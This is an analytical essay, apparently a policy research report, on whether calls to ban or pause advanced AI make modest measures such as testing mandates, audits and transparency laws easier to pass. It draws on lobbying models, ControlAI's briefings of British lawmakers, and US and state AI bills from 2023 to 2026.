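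The agenda-setter model shows that even a sincere concession can weaken a law. If companies voluntarily move from 0 to 2 on the strictness scale and there is no threat of a ban, current practice is only 1 point from the deciding legislator's ideal of 3, and the legislator will refuse any bill above 4. If the companies move to 3, no stricter bill can pass. In Baron's model, too, the company restrains itself just enough to leave the legislature in gridlock. If the companies' promises sound like a 2 but amount to 0.5, the legislator still refuses any bill above 4, but would have accepted one as strict as 5.5 if they had known the truth.

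Experiments reported in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* support this worry. Relatively modest voluntary environmental programmes made voters, activists and government officials less inclined to seek much stricter regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part, which would be easier to arrange among a handful of frontier AI companies than in most industries.

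Maxwell and colleagues are more optimistic about such bargains. They show that, under certain conditions, voluntary cuts leave both companies and consumers better off than a fight over a law would, partly because both save lobbying costs. But they assume that the cuts are binding and that consumers can see how large they are, and a company's promise to test its models carefully may meet neither condition. The objection is therefore much stronger against voluntary promises than against a testing mandate with independent auditors and penalties, although a legislature can write a cosmetic law too.

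The promise of self-regulation can also delay a law. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2015) models a regulator who holds back in the hope that a company will act by itself, and a company that acts only if it expects the regulator to step in. But Egorov and Harstad also find that a boycott makes public regulation more likely when a regulator is present. They write that activists boycotted Nestlé for years over its marketing of infant formula and got no credible voluntary change, but governments acted, and in 2003 India effectively banned the company's promotions.

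Defenders of pressure can also reply that weak measures may be the only ones available. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, considers governments that turn to weak voluntary agreements because political opposition has made environmental taxes impossible. A cosmetic concession does no harm to a strong law that had no chance of passing, but it does harm when it satisfies people who would otherwise have kept pushing until the law passed.

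It is hard to tell whether fear of a ban explains AI companies' support for mild bills. Anthropic's draft bill fits the theory, but a company might propose such a bill because it thinks the rules are right, or because it wants to avoid differing state laws rather than a ban. Timing would be better evidence. If companies' support for testing mandates rose whenever a ban gained votes and fell whenever it lost them, the threat of a ban would be a much more plausible explanation.

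## When do policymakers dismiss a maximal demand or stop engaging?

Legislators in Britain and the United States have been more willing to listen to warnings that AI could cause human extinction than many people in AI policy expected. It is less clear whether they are as willing to listen to calls for a ban, because most of the advocates who report friendly meetings were asking for something milder. In bargaining experiments, people who make an extreme opening offer lose some deals, but a policymaker who stops engaging with a campaigner may also stop listening to the campaigner's allies.

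### What a radical proposal can cost

Some people who work on AI policy in Washington think campaigners pay too much attention to the Overton window and too little to their own credibility. Officials are short of time, so they judge a proposal quickly, by who supports it and whether those people seem sensible. If a proposal sounds wild, an official may dismiss the people who made it, their allies, and the milder ideas they support.

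This objection covers three harms. An official may ignore the demand, which wastes the campaigners' effort but doesn't make a testing mandate harder to pass. An official may stop meeting the group, which then can't ask for a testing mandate either. Or an official may hold the demand against other groups, so that a think tank that never wanted a ban struggles to get its proposed audit rules considered.

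Whether calls for a ban help modest measures depends mostly on how much they harm other groups. PauseAI may accept losing its own access to legislators, but if officials also blame a think tank for those calls, PauseAI's choice damages the think tank's reputation too.

### What do officials complain about?

One advocate who has met many policymakers said in 2024 that radical beliefs don't put them off. When the advocate asked some 20 to 40 policymakers outside AI safety circles what annoys them about meetings, none mentioned radical ideas. The closest complaint was about groups that don't understand why their idea can't happen quickly, for example because a particular committee has to approve it first. The advocate concluded that people lose officials' goodwill by being uninformed or rude, wasting time, or having nothing specific to request.

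Informal interviews like these are weak evidence. Even if the policymakers had been a random sample and had answered frankly, a fair number of officials could still mind radical ideas. If 14% of all policymakers minded, a random sample of 20 would include none of them about 5% of the time. The same is true for a sample of 40 if 7% minded. The sample also wasn't random, and policymakers who refuse to meet radical groups wouldn't have had any meetings with them to complain about.

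The critics respond that a more radical proposal needs a better explanation. It usually needs a more complicated procedure too. Amending an existing export control law is fairly simple, but creating an agency to license training runs is not, so someone who proposes the agency has more chances to look ignorant of how government works.

An example with made-up numbers shows how much extra support a startling proposal might need. Suppose an official thinks that one in three familiar proposals deserves an hour's attention, but only one in 20 startling ones does. Suppose also that eminent scientists support half of the startling proposals that deserve attention and 5% of those that don't. If the official learns that eminent scientists support a startling proposal, the chance they give it of deserving attention should rise from 5% to about 34%, roughly the same as for a familiar proposal without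 such support.

ControlAI's briefings in Britain rely on this kind of support. García Martínez (2025) explains in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that an adviser who says AI could cause extinction has to prove it alone. ControlAI's advisers therefore start with a 2023 statement in which Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of AI companies called for reducing that risk. The politicians read the list of signatories and sometimes remark that even Bill Gates signed.

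### "Bombing datacenters"

The most notorious maximal demand came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI, in TIME on 29 March 2023. He thought the pause letter, published shortly before, asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. If a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster of AI chips, he wrote, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

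The next day, Peter Doocy of Fox News raised both demands with Karine Jean-Pierre, the White House press secretary. *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), the official White House transcript, records different reactions to the two. When Doocy asked whether the government would regulate AI as the letter's signatories wanted, Jean-Pierre pointed to principles the administration had published in October 2022 and to a "comprehensive process" already under way. Doocy then quoted Yudkowsky's view that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked if she agreed that this didn't sound good. The room laughed, and so did Jean-Pierre, who remarked on Doocy's delivery.

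But she offered little more in response to the milder demand. She mentioned the comprehensive process in both answers and announced no new policy in either. She also said that the administration was taking the subject "very seriously". Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* reported that the National Security Council had still not commented on the proposed moratorium more than 24 hours after the outlet asked. It also quoted two senators, a Republican and a Democrat, who were interested in overseeing AI. The laughter was embarrassing for Yudkowsky's side, but nothing in these exchanges shows that it hurt milder proposals.

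People who already worried about AI disagreed about whether the article would do harm. In the comments on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a forum post that quoted it at length, one reader expected the article to damage the movement's credibility and put off people who still wanted to use AI to improve the world. Another reader tested this by sending the article to four friends outside the field. One friend thought it made sense to slow AI development drastically, while another favoured safeguards but found the article overwrought.

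People soon began describing Yudkowsky's airstrike proposal without its conditions. Futurism, a technology news site, quoted the passage with its conditions and suggested that he might be worth listening to, but the article's web address included the words "bomb datacenters". In the forum discussion, one critic argued against bombing Chinese data centres, although Yudkowsky had not named a target country. Someone else in AI policy later described the proposal as nuking data centres. Yudkowsky had written that countries should accept some risk of nuclear war to enforce the moratorium, but the strikes he proposed were not nuclear.

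By 2024, people in Washington were using "bombing datacenters" as a stock example of an extreme policy. One person who works on AI policy there reported that mentioning it sometimes seemed to make a less radical idea look reasonable (a contrast effect). The same person also heard it cited as proof that "doomers" want crazy things and deserve no attention (assimilation), and often as a sign that doomers don't understand politics. Nobody seems to have counted which use is more common.

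People remember Yudkowsky's article for the use of force, not the moratorium. This fits the experiments by Simpson and colleagues, in which a group's tactics affected opinion more than its demands did. Yudkowsky could probably have done less harm to his allies by asking for the same moratorium without mentioning airstrikes. But critics would then have asked how the agreement would deal with a country that refused to join, and an evasive answer would have hurt his credibility too.

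Opponents can also link campaigners to violence they never proposed. In April 2026 someone fired 13 rounds into the front door of an Indianapolis councilman's home and left a note reading "No Data Centers". The Daily Wire ran an opinion piece about the shooting headlined *A.I. Doomers Turn Murderous*, although the note didn't mention extinction or superintelligence. After another attack that year, people in AI safety condemned the violence, but Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggested that the attack might have been a foreseeable result of raising the alarm before building a broad coalition. Moderate groups would probably suffer some guilt by association even if nobody called for a ban.

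### Congressional staff after the article

If Yudkowsky's article had made many policymakers in Washington unwilling to meet advocates, advocates should have noticed within weeks. In May and June 2023, Akash, then working at the non-profit Center for AI Safety, had 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff. Akash had wondered whether staffers would laugh at extinction risk as science fiction. Instead, Akash and hath report in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* that most had no strong views and were glad to meet someone who would answer basic questions. A few were already worried about AI like Skynet, the system that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films.

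Friendly meetings rarely led to action. About 10% of the offices were thinking of introducing AI legislation or playing a large part in someone else's. Akash counted only about four staffers who cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to help advance a bill. Others were glad that somebody else was working on the problem.

Akash was promoting a licensing system, not a ban, and usually mentioned loss of control over AI only as one item in a longer list of dangers. The meetings are therefore decent evidence that the article hadn't made staffers unwilling to discuss a modest measure, at least in the offices that replied to Akash's emails. They are much weaker evidence of how the same staffers would have received a call to halt development.

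### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

ControlAI has been more direct about extinction. When it first showed its campaign statement to staffers and MPs, they told the group that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", according to García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. Many politicians then signed it:

| Date | Meetings so far | Support so far |
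|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | More than 70 parliamentarians | About one in three of those it met |
| February 2026 | 140 first briefings, 126 of them with parliamentarians in person and 14 with staff only | More than 100 parliamentarians |
| May 2026 | More than 160 meetings | 125 parliamentarians, and about 48.5% of those who hadn't signed before their meeting |

The first two rows come from ControlAI's accounts. The last row comes from *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, whose authors collaborate with ControlAI and let it comment on a draft. The signatories include members of both Houses of Parliament and of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. ControlAI lists Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, among the supporters.

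The first ten or so signatures were the hardest to get, because early supporters had no colleagues to point to. Once there were 40 to 50, supporters began introducing ControlAI to other members. This helps explain why the share who signed rose, but García Martínez also credits events outside the campaign, such as the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the visible speed of AI progress.

These signatures refute the prediction that nobody would sign, but the text was milder than the word "extinction" suggests. It attributes the extinction warning to Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads. The politicians who signed it were asking the British government to deliver "on its promise to introduce binding regulation".

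ControlAI began calling for a ban later, as members came to know the subject. In December 2025 some MPs called for a ban on superintelligence in debates and articles, and a month later the House of Lords debated an international moratorium. Alex Sobel already supported the campaign when he introduced ControlAI's ban bill in September 2026. In March he and 11 co-sponsors from three parties had proposed an amendment that would let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. So at least one legislator went from supporting regulation to proposing a ban. The signature counts don't show how many other supporters would do the same.

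Similarly, in Canada, ControlAI's outreach contributed to a series of parliamentary hearings on AI risk. The witnesses included people from ControlAI, MIRI and the Future of Life Institute, according to Andrea's *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report*. Parliament heard from them even though all three organisations have called for a halt or a prohibition.

### The people who never replied

These figures cover only legislators who agreed to meet, and someone who sets aside 45 minutes for a briefing on AI risk is probably not typical. Suppose a group emails 1,000 legislators, 150 agree to a meeting, and half of those sign. The group can truthfully report that it persuaded 50% of the legislators it met, but that is only 7.5% of those it contacted. Its records also wouldn't show whether any of the other 850 saw the word "extinction" and decided never to deal with the group.

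Legislators who don't reply aren't necessarily hostile. García Martínez found that they often replied only after several reminders, and that some thanked ControlAI for persisting. By May 2026, roughly 46 of the 650 members of the House of Commons (7%) had signed. The other 93% include members who disagree, never saw the email, or hadn't yet been contacted by ControlAI.

British parliamentarians are too polite to tell visitors that an idea is stupid, so some dismissals go unnoticed in meetings. ControlAI therefore judges its meetings by what people do afterwards, such as signing the statement or introducing a colleague. Signing is the stricter test, and slightly more than half of the people it met didn't sign, either because they were unconvinced or because they were unwilling to show support in public.

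### Was respectability ever the obstacle?

Gabriel Alfour, who devised ControlAI's campaign, argues in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (2026) that most policymakers have never heard of superintelligence or the risk of extinction from it. In his view, policymakers lack information, but most AI policy organisations act as if the difficulty were persuasion, and so they worry about respectability and the Overton window. Before the campaign began, many experts had warned ControlAI that it couldn't talk to politicians about superintelligence or extinction risk and should discuss current issues instead. By February 2026, 112 British lawmakers had supported the campaign.

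Alfour is right that those experts were too pessimistic, and ControlAI's briefings suggest that ignorance about AI was common. Around 80–85% of the parliamentarians it had met by May 2025 were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. One staffer thought ChatGPT was good only for producing mediocre chicken recipes.

An official who knows nothing about AI can't check an argument about superintelligence and has to judge the people making it, so their credibility matters more. ControlAI didn't need to be respectable itself, because it could use the 2023 statement to show that respectable people, including company heads, shared its fears. No comparable list of company heads supports a ban, so a campaigner who moves from describing the danger to proposing a ban loses some of that help.

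Some policymakers have heard about the danger and dismissed it. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, mostly agrees with Alfour. It estimates that at least a third of the policymakers its author had met in international forums didn't know that serious people see a big problem. But it also reports the policy writer Dean Ball's impression, after an AI summit in Delhi, that talk of artificial general intelligence is slightly discrediting in global policy circles, where people see it as an American imperialist idea. Ball did change some minds there with the help of a report.

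Groups that avoid naming specific risks for fear of being dismissed can't find out whether that fear is justified. The essay describes a joint submission to an international consultation from about ten civil society groups, most of which had already signed a public call for limits on AI. The submission named no specific risk because the groups worried that an official who disagreed about one would stop reading. CeSIA declined to sign and sent its own submission, which named the risks.

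### Who gets a meeting at all?

Access to policymakers depends heavily on who is asking, whatever they ask for. The CeSIA essay cites figures from Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, on 97 meetings about AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023. Of these, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics.

In Britain, the gap between ControlAI and industry is much wider. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* counts at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its supporters between late 2024 and the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. This is weak evidence of a penalty for talking about extinction, because other groups outside the industry also had few meetings. At the department responsible for AI, Google and DeepMind alone had 37 meetings, while all non-industry groups together had 28. ControlAI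 had also put most of its effort into MPs and peers outside the government, so it would have had few ministerial meetings anyway.

Neither set of figures shows a group losing access because it demanded a ban. Counting one group's meetings before and after it made the demand would give better evidence, and ControlAI's ban bill provides an opportunity to do this. Researchers could also run an experiment to test for guilt by association. They could send some legislators one group's call for a ban, then see whether those legislators were less likely than others to grant a different group a meeting about testing.

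Elected politicians take a smaller risk with their access, because colleagues who vote against their proposals can't shut them out of the legislature. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic representative from New York, proposed a national moratorium on new data centres. Most lawmakers in both parties rejected the idea, according to Fortune's *Bernie Sanders and AOC launch bill to ban new data center construction* (2026). Doug Burgum, the interior secretary, said a moratorium would be like "a complete capitulation" to China, The Washington Times (2026) reported. Six months later Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence.

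### When is dismissal likely?

Policymakers can dismiss an unknown campaigner much more easily than a senator, but campaigners can gain some standing. ControlAI started with no contacts in Parliament. By July 2026, Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the House of Lords, was leading its push to have AI recognised as a security threat (Ahmed, 2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*).

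The response also depends on the policymaker. García Martínez found that party generally didn't make a big difference, despite expecting it to. Meetings varied more with a member's background, such as training in computer science or an interest in other problems that require international cooperation. Legislators without a settled view on AI also have less reason to end the conversation than a minister who has publicly rejected a moratorium. If an official's objection is that China would take the lead, repeating warnings about extinction won't answer it and will waste the official's time.

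A good explanation must also be easy for the listener to repeat. Legislators who support a campaign will have to defend it to voters and colleagues in their own words, and they are reluctant to speak about something they can't easily recall. The explanation must address the listener's assumptions too. One parliamentarian told ControlAI that a company's board would stop it from building anything too dangerous. Someone who believes that has no reason to consider a ban, and will find the idea extreme until the campaigner asks whether boards always prevent harm.

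A call for a ban can leave a legislator with no action to take. One parliamentarian interrupted a briefing to say, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." A single member can't prohibit superintelligence but can question a minister, sign a statement or propose an amendment. Many of the congressional staffers Akash met wanted to see draft legislation, which Akash didn't have. If a campaigner who asks for a ban also brings a short draft on emergency shutdown powers, the office has something it can use, even if the legislator thinks the ban is absurd.

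## What happened to modest AI measures after calls for a ban or a pause?

Governments have adopted several modest AI measures since the pause letter of March 2023, but there is little evidence that calls for a pause or a ban helped those measures pass. The best example of a strict proposal making way for a milder one comes from California, but the strict proposal there was a safety bill that would have let development continue.

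### What would we see if the tactic worked?

If demanding a ban makes modest measures look reasonable, we would expect sponsors to present their bills as the alternative to a ban, and undecided legislators to cite this as a reason to support them. We would also expect the bills to get further than they would have without the demand. If anchoring affects the figures in a law, such as compute thresholds and fines, they should move towards those in the demand.

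Sponsors' statements are easy to check, but they are better evidence when they mention a ban than when they don't. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a ban demand helped a particular bill, and that the sponsor would mention the ban 40% of the time if the demand had helped and 10% of the time if it hadn't. Your estimate should rise to 80% if the sponsor mentions the ban, but fall only to 40% if the sponsor doesn't. A sponsor may not mention a ban that helped, because legislators may find a bill milder by comparison without noticing why, and because the sponsor may want to avoid being associated with the ban.

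It is much harder to check whether calls for a ban helped a modest bill get further, because the same worries can produce both, and proposals with a common cause tend to appear together even if neither affects the other. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described Democrats as split between compromise and sweeping regulation, and suggested that growing public anxiety about AI had contributed to both.

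### The pause letter and Biden's executive order

On 30 October 2023, seven months after the pause letter, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents power over industry for national defence, to introduce compute reporting. Any company training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or planning to, had to tell the government about the training, how it protected the finished model from theft, and the results of its safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10<sup>23</sup>. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. The order did not require companies to get permission for the training or the clusters.

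The timing fits the argument, but the threshold shows little sign of anchoring. The letter had asked laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, which outside researchers estimate took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The order's threshold was about five times higher, and no model known at the time had reached it. A company could therefore have used several times as much computation as GPT-4 took, which the letter asked laboratories not to do, without having to report it. There is no sign that the government would have set the threshold even higher without the letter, though it might have.

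Officials also had other reasons to act. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 about a week before the letter. The White House had published its principles for AI before either release. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate committee that the government should consider licensing the most capable models, and in July seven companies promised the White House that they would test their models before release. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that watching a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as the villain had added to Biden's concerns.

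The letter asked for tracking of large pools of computing power as well as a pause, so it may have contributed even if reporting was neither a concession nor made more attractive by contrast with a pause. Roussel and colleagues cite polling in which about 60% of respondents supported the six-month pause. That support would have given a president a reason to do something about AI even if he thought a pause was a bad idea. The order gives AI's promise and its dangers as the reasons for acting, and never presents reporting as an alternative to a pause.

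Calls for a pause didn't stop Biden's order from looking extreme, either. In their July 2024 platform, Republicans called the order "dangerous", said it hindered innovation and promised to repeal it. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. It had lasted less than 15 months, and the Commerce Department had not finished a rule that would have required quarterly reports. The timing is consistent with the letter having helped, but nothing else about the case favours that explanation over the others.

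### California's second attempt

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The California Senate passed it 32 to 1 that May, and the legislature approved an amended version in August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by the same senator.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
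|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and over $100 million in training costs | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with the heaviest duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, and don't release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of it | Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and follow it |
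| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut a model down fully | No such duty |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Maximum fine | For a first violation that caused harm, 10% of the cost of the computing used in training | $1 million per violation |

This case is unusually close to the door-in-the-face experiments. The same person made both requests, the same governor refused the first and granted the second, and the retreat was easy to see. At least one important supporter used the stricter bill to defend the milder one. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it contrasted the bill's disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. By the test above, that is much better evidence than anything in the case of Biden's order.

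Newsom's reasons for the veto also don't rule out a contrast effect. In his veto message, he objected that SB 1047 applied only to the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security. But SB 53 has the same compute threshold, so that objection can't fully explain why he signed one bill and not the other.

Several other factors could explain why Newsom signed SB 53 after vetoing SB 1047. After the veto, he asked a group of academics for advice, and their June 2025 report recommended transparency, whistleblower protection and incident reporting, which became the core of SB 53. Complying had also become easier, because most of the large developers had by then published safety plans. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and Wiener added the main transparency duties to SB 53 about a week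 later. A year also passed between the veto and the signing of SB 53, and the door-in-the-face technique works only when the delay is brief.

Newsom may not have needed to veto a stricter bill before he would sign a mild one. The day before he vetoed SB 1047, he signed AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of the data they use to train generative AI. However, SB 1047 was already awaiting his decision and may have made AB 2013 look mild by comparison.

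Nobody involved in the California bills asked for a ban, but the fact that other people did may have hurt SB 1047. One of the bill's sponsoring organisations was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 statement on extinction, and some opponents dismissed the bill as the work of "doomers". Wiener usually defended the bill by saying that it asked companies to do what they had already promised, which compares it with the companies' own commitments rather than with a pause. California therefore provides moderate evidence that a strict safety bill can help a milder one, but very little evidence about the effect of calls for a ban or a pause.

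### New York copies California

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by Alex Bores in the Assembly and Andrew Gounardes in the Senate. The bill would have prohibited large developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after its sponsors agreed to amendments that made it much more like California's SB 53. The amendments removed the prohibition on release and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Some of the Act remained stricter than California's law. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and New York will have a dedicated office to oversee developers.

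Hochul presented the Act as building on California's framework and creating a common standard for the two states. Calls for a pause played no visible part. If anything acted as an anchor, it was California's SB 53, which pulled New York's law towards weaker rules. Trump had also signed an order earlier that month directing federal officials to challenge state AI laws, which gave Hochul another reason to stay close to a law that companies had already accepted.

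Other figures have spread in the same way. Biden's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations survived after his order was revoked, because SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act all used it. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The FRONTIER Act in Congress uses the same two figures, according to PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act*, and so does Anthropic's draft bill, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026).

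MIRI's proposed cap of 10<sup>24</sup> operations is one hundredth of the figure in these laws, and none of them moved towards it. So legislators seem to start from the numbers in other modest measures. This may not be psychological anchoring, since copying a definition saves work and companies prefer to meet the same definition everywhere.

### Congress in 2026

The most direct test of whether calls for a ban make modest rules easier to pass came in 2026, when a ban bill and a bill on independent audits were pending in Congress at the same time.

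| Date in 2026 | Proposal | Main provision | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Data-centre moratorium (Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez) | No new AI data centres until Congress passes an AI safety law | Introduced |
| June | Great American AI Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | Transparency, audits and a three-year override of state laws on AI development | Discussion draft |
| 23 July | FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Audits, incident reports and emergency orders | Sent to two House committees |
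| 3 September | Stop Rogue AI Act (Gottheimer and Lawler) | Voluntary guidelines for using AI agents | Introduced |
| 23 September | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, H.R. 10538 | Permanent ban on superintelligence, and a pause on advanced AI until a new department writes rules | Introduced |
| 16 October | Anthropic's draft | Independent evaluations, and a court order to block a model | Leaked, not introduced |

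The order of events is a problem for the argument. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released their draft three months before Sanders and Casar announced the ban. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), that draft already contained the main parts of the FRONTIER Act, including audits by government-licensed organisations.

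According to BillTrack50's summary, the FRONTIER Act would also let the Commerce Secretary temporarily halt the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) adds that a developer could challenge the order at a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify it. Violations would cost up to $10 million per day, and deliberate ones would be crimes. These provisions are tough for a modest measure, but the sponsors had written them by July, so the ban bill's 20-year prison sentences can't have anchored them.

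In June, Trahan was already presenting the draft as a balanced position, saying it would address the threats from AI "without smothering American innovation". Rep. Jay Obernolte's office justified the bill in similar terms in July. The less attractive alternative that the sponsors could point to was a patchwork of state laws, not a ban. State laws were a more credible threat than a ban because California and New York had already passed theirs.

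This doesn't rule out some influence from the earlier calls for a pause. By June, members of Congress had heard of the *Statement on Superintelligence* and the proposed data-centre moratorium, and "smothering" may have been an indirect reference to such ideas. But Trahan's critics on the left didn't treat the draft as a sensible middle option. A commission of House Democrats refused to support it because it "does not meet the enormity of the moment", and unions and civil liberties groups opposed its override of state laws. On the right, the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, said he would look to a committee chairman for AI legislation rather than to Obernolte.

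### Did the ban bill help after September?

The clearest call for a middle position came from outside Congress. On the day Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, credited them with taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A contrast effect would need many statements like this one, but Steinhauser's didn't recommend the FRONTIER Act or any other bill as the measured approach. On the same occasion, Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked for an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards, but he didn't present it as an alternative to the ban either.

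Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act on the day Sanders and Casar first announced their plans for a ban, so the announcement can't have prompted the milder bill. Common Dreams compared the bill unfavorably with the ban, pointing out that the bill's guidelines were voluntary. Gottheimer was also one of the leaders of the commission that had found Trahan's draft inadequate to the moment, so legislators who call one bill too weak may still sponsor a weaker one on a different part of the problem.

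The bills moved little. As of mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists six sponsors and no action since the House sent the bill to two committees in July. A useful test would be to count the members who signed on to the FRONTIER Act before and after 3 September, and ask the later ones why they did.

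The ban bill hasn't clearly been dismissed as a fringe idea, though. After the November elections, Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, wanted a pause, industry regulation and a ban on superintelligence to top the party's agenda "on day one". Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, described the bill as gaining support but was unsure whether moderate Democrats would back it. Ansari asked for the three measures together, so moderates who want only regulation would have to separate it from the ban before the ban could make it look mild by comparison.

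Sanders's bills do contain something like the trade that the argument describes. Both the data-centre moratorium and the ban bill's pause would end once safety rules were in place, so a company that wanted to resume work would have a reason to want those rules quickly. The moratorium's sponsors presented it as a way to allow time for strong federal rules, according to Noor, in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*. But the trade works only if Congress passes the moratorium or the pause, or seems likely to.

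Another of Sanders's proposals produced something closer to anchoring. On 1 June he proposed a public fund that would own half of each major AI company. Four days later Trump told reporters that he would soon meet AI companies to discuss government stakes in them, and talked about giving "pieces" to the public. Sanders thought Trump was responding to public discomfort with the power of the wealthy. Sanders's very large demand seems to have led Trump, an unlikely supporter, to consider a smaller version of it. However, Trump probably didn't need Sanders to give him the idea, because his government had already taken a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in 2025.

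### The draft that was milder still

The argument can also be tested lower on the scale of strictness, by comparing the FRONTIER Act with Anthropic's milder draft. The Act hurt the draft among AI safety advocates, whereas it should have helped if the argument were right that a stricter proposal makes a milder one look reasonable.

Both bills require outside evaluators and override many state laws on frontier AI. But Hashim points out that Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves, while the FRONTIER Act would license them. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but the draft doesn't require it to consider the harm from releasing the model. Hashim did find that the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act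 in some ways, including its rules on company security and on models that escape containment.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, said Anthropic's leaked draft bill made him "viscerally angry". Within days Anthropic's head of federal affairs conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough", and Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the company would revise the bill. The stricter FRONTIER Act gave critics a standard they could use to call the draft weak. A stricter proposal can also improve a milder one this way, by raising expectations rather than by making the milder one look like a sensible compromise.

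This is a limited test of contrast because it involves safety advocates, and contrast mainly wins over people in the middle, such as undecided legislators. A senator who dislikes regulation might find Anthropic's draft attractive because the FRONTIER Act goes further.

The draft also doesn't look like a response to the ban bill. An Anthropic spokesperson described it as a version of the "sensible policies" that the company had been advocating to lawmakers since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). That advocacy began three months before Sanders and Casar announced the ban. The company might still have been worried about stricter laws in general. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thought it was mainly afraid of the government enforcing rules against Anthropic in particular.

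Events in Congress show bill sponsors and companies responding more to state laws and to each other than to the demand for a ban. The ban bill is only a few months old, so this conclusion could change.

### Britain waits for an international agreement

In Britain the campaign has won many supporters, but no domestic law has followed. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models, and ControlAI's statement asks the government to keep that promise. In September 2026, a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill, and Alex Sobel introduced his bill to ban superintelligence.

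On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on other countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In his office's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. But *Business Quarter* reported in December that Burnham wanted international principles before a British AI bill.

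The speech gives a stronger warning about AI than most earlier British government statements, and the warning resembles what ControlAI tells members of Parliament. The proposed compact contains modest measures, such as audits and disclosure. A supporter of the argument could see these as the government's response to a demand for a ban. But Burnham may simply have found the warnings convincing, or have been reacting to the same incidents as everyone else, and he hasn't presented the compact as the moderate alternative to Sobel's bill.

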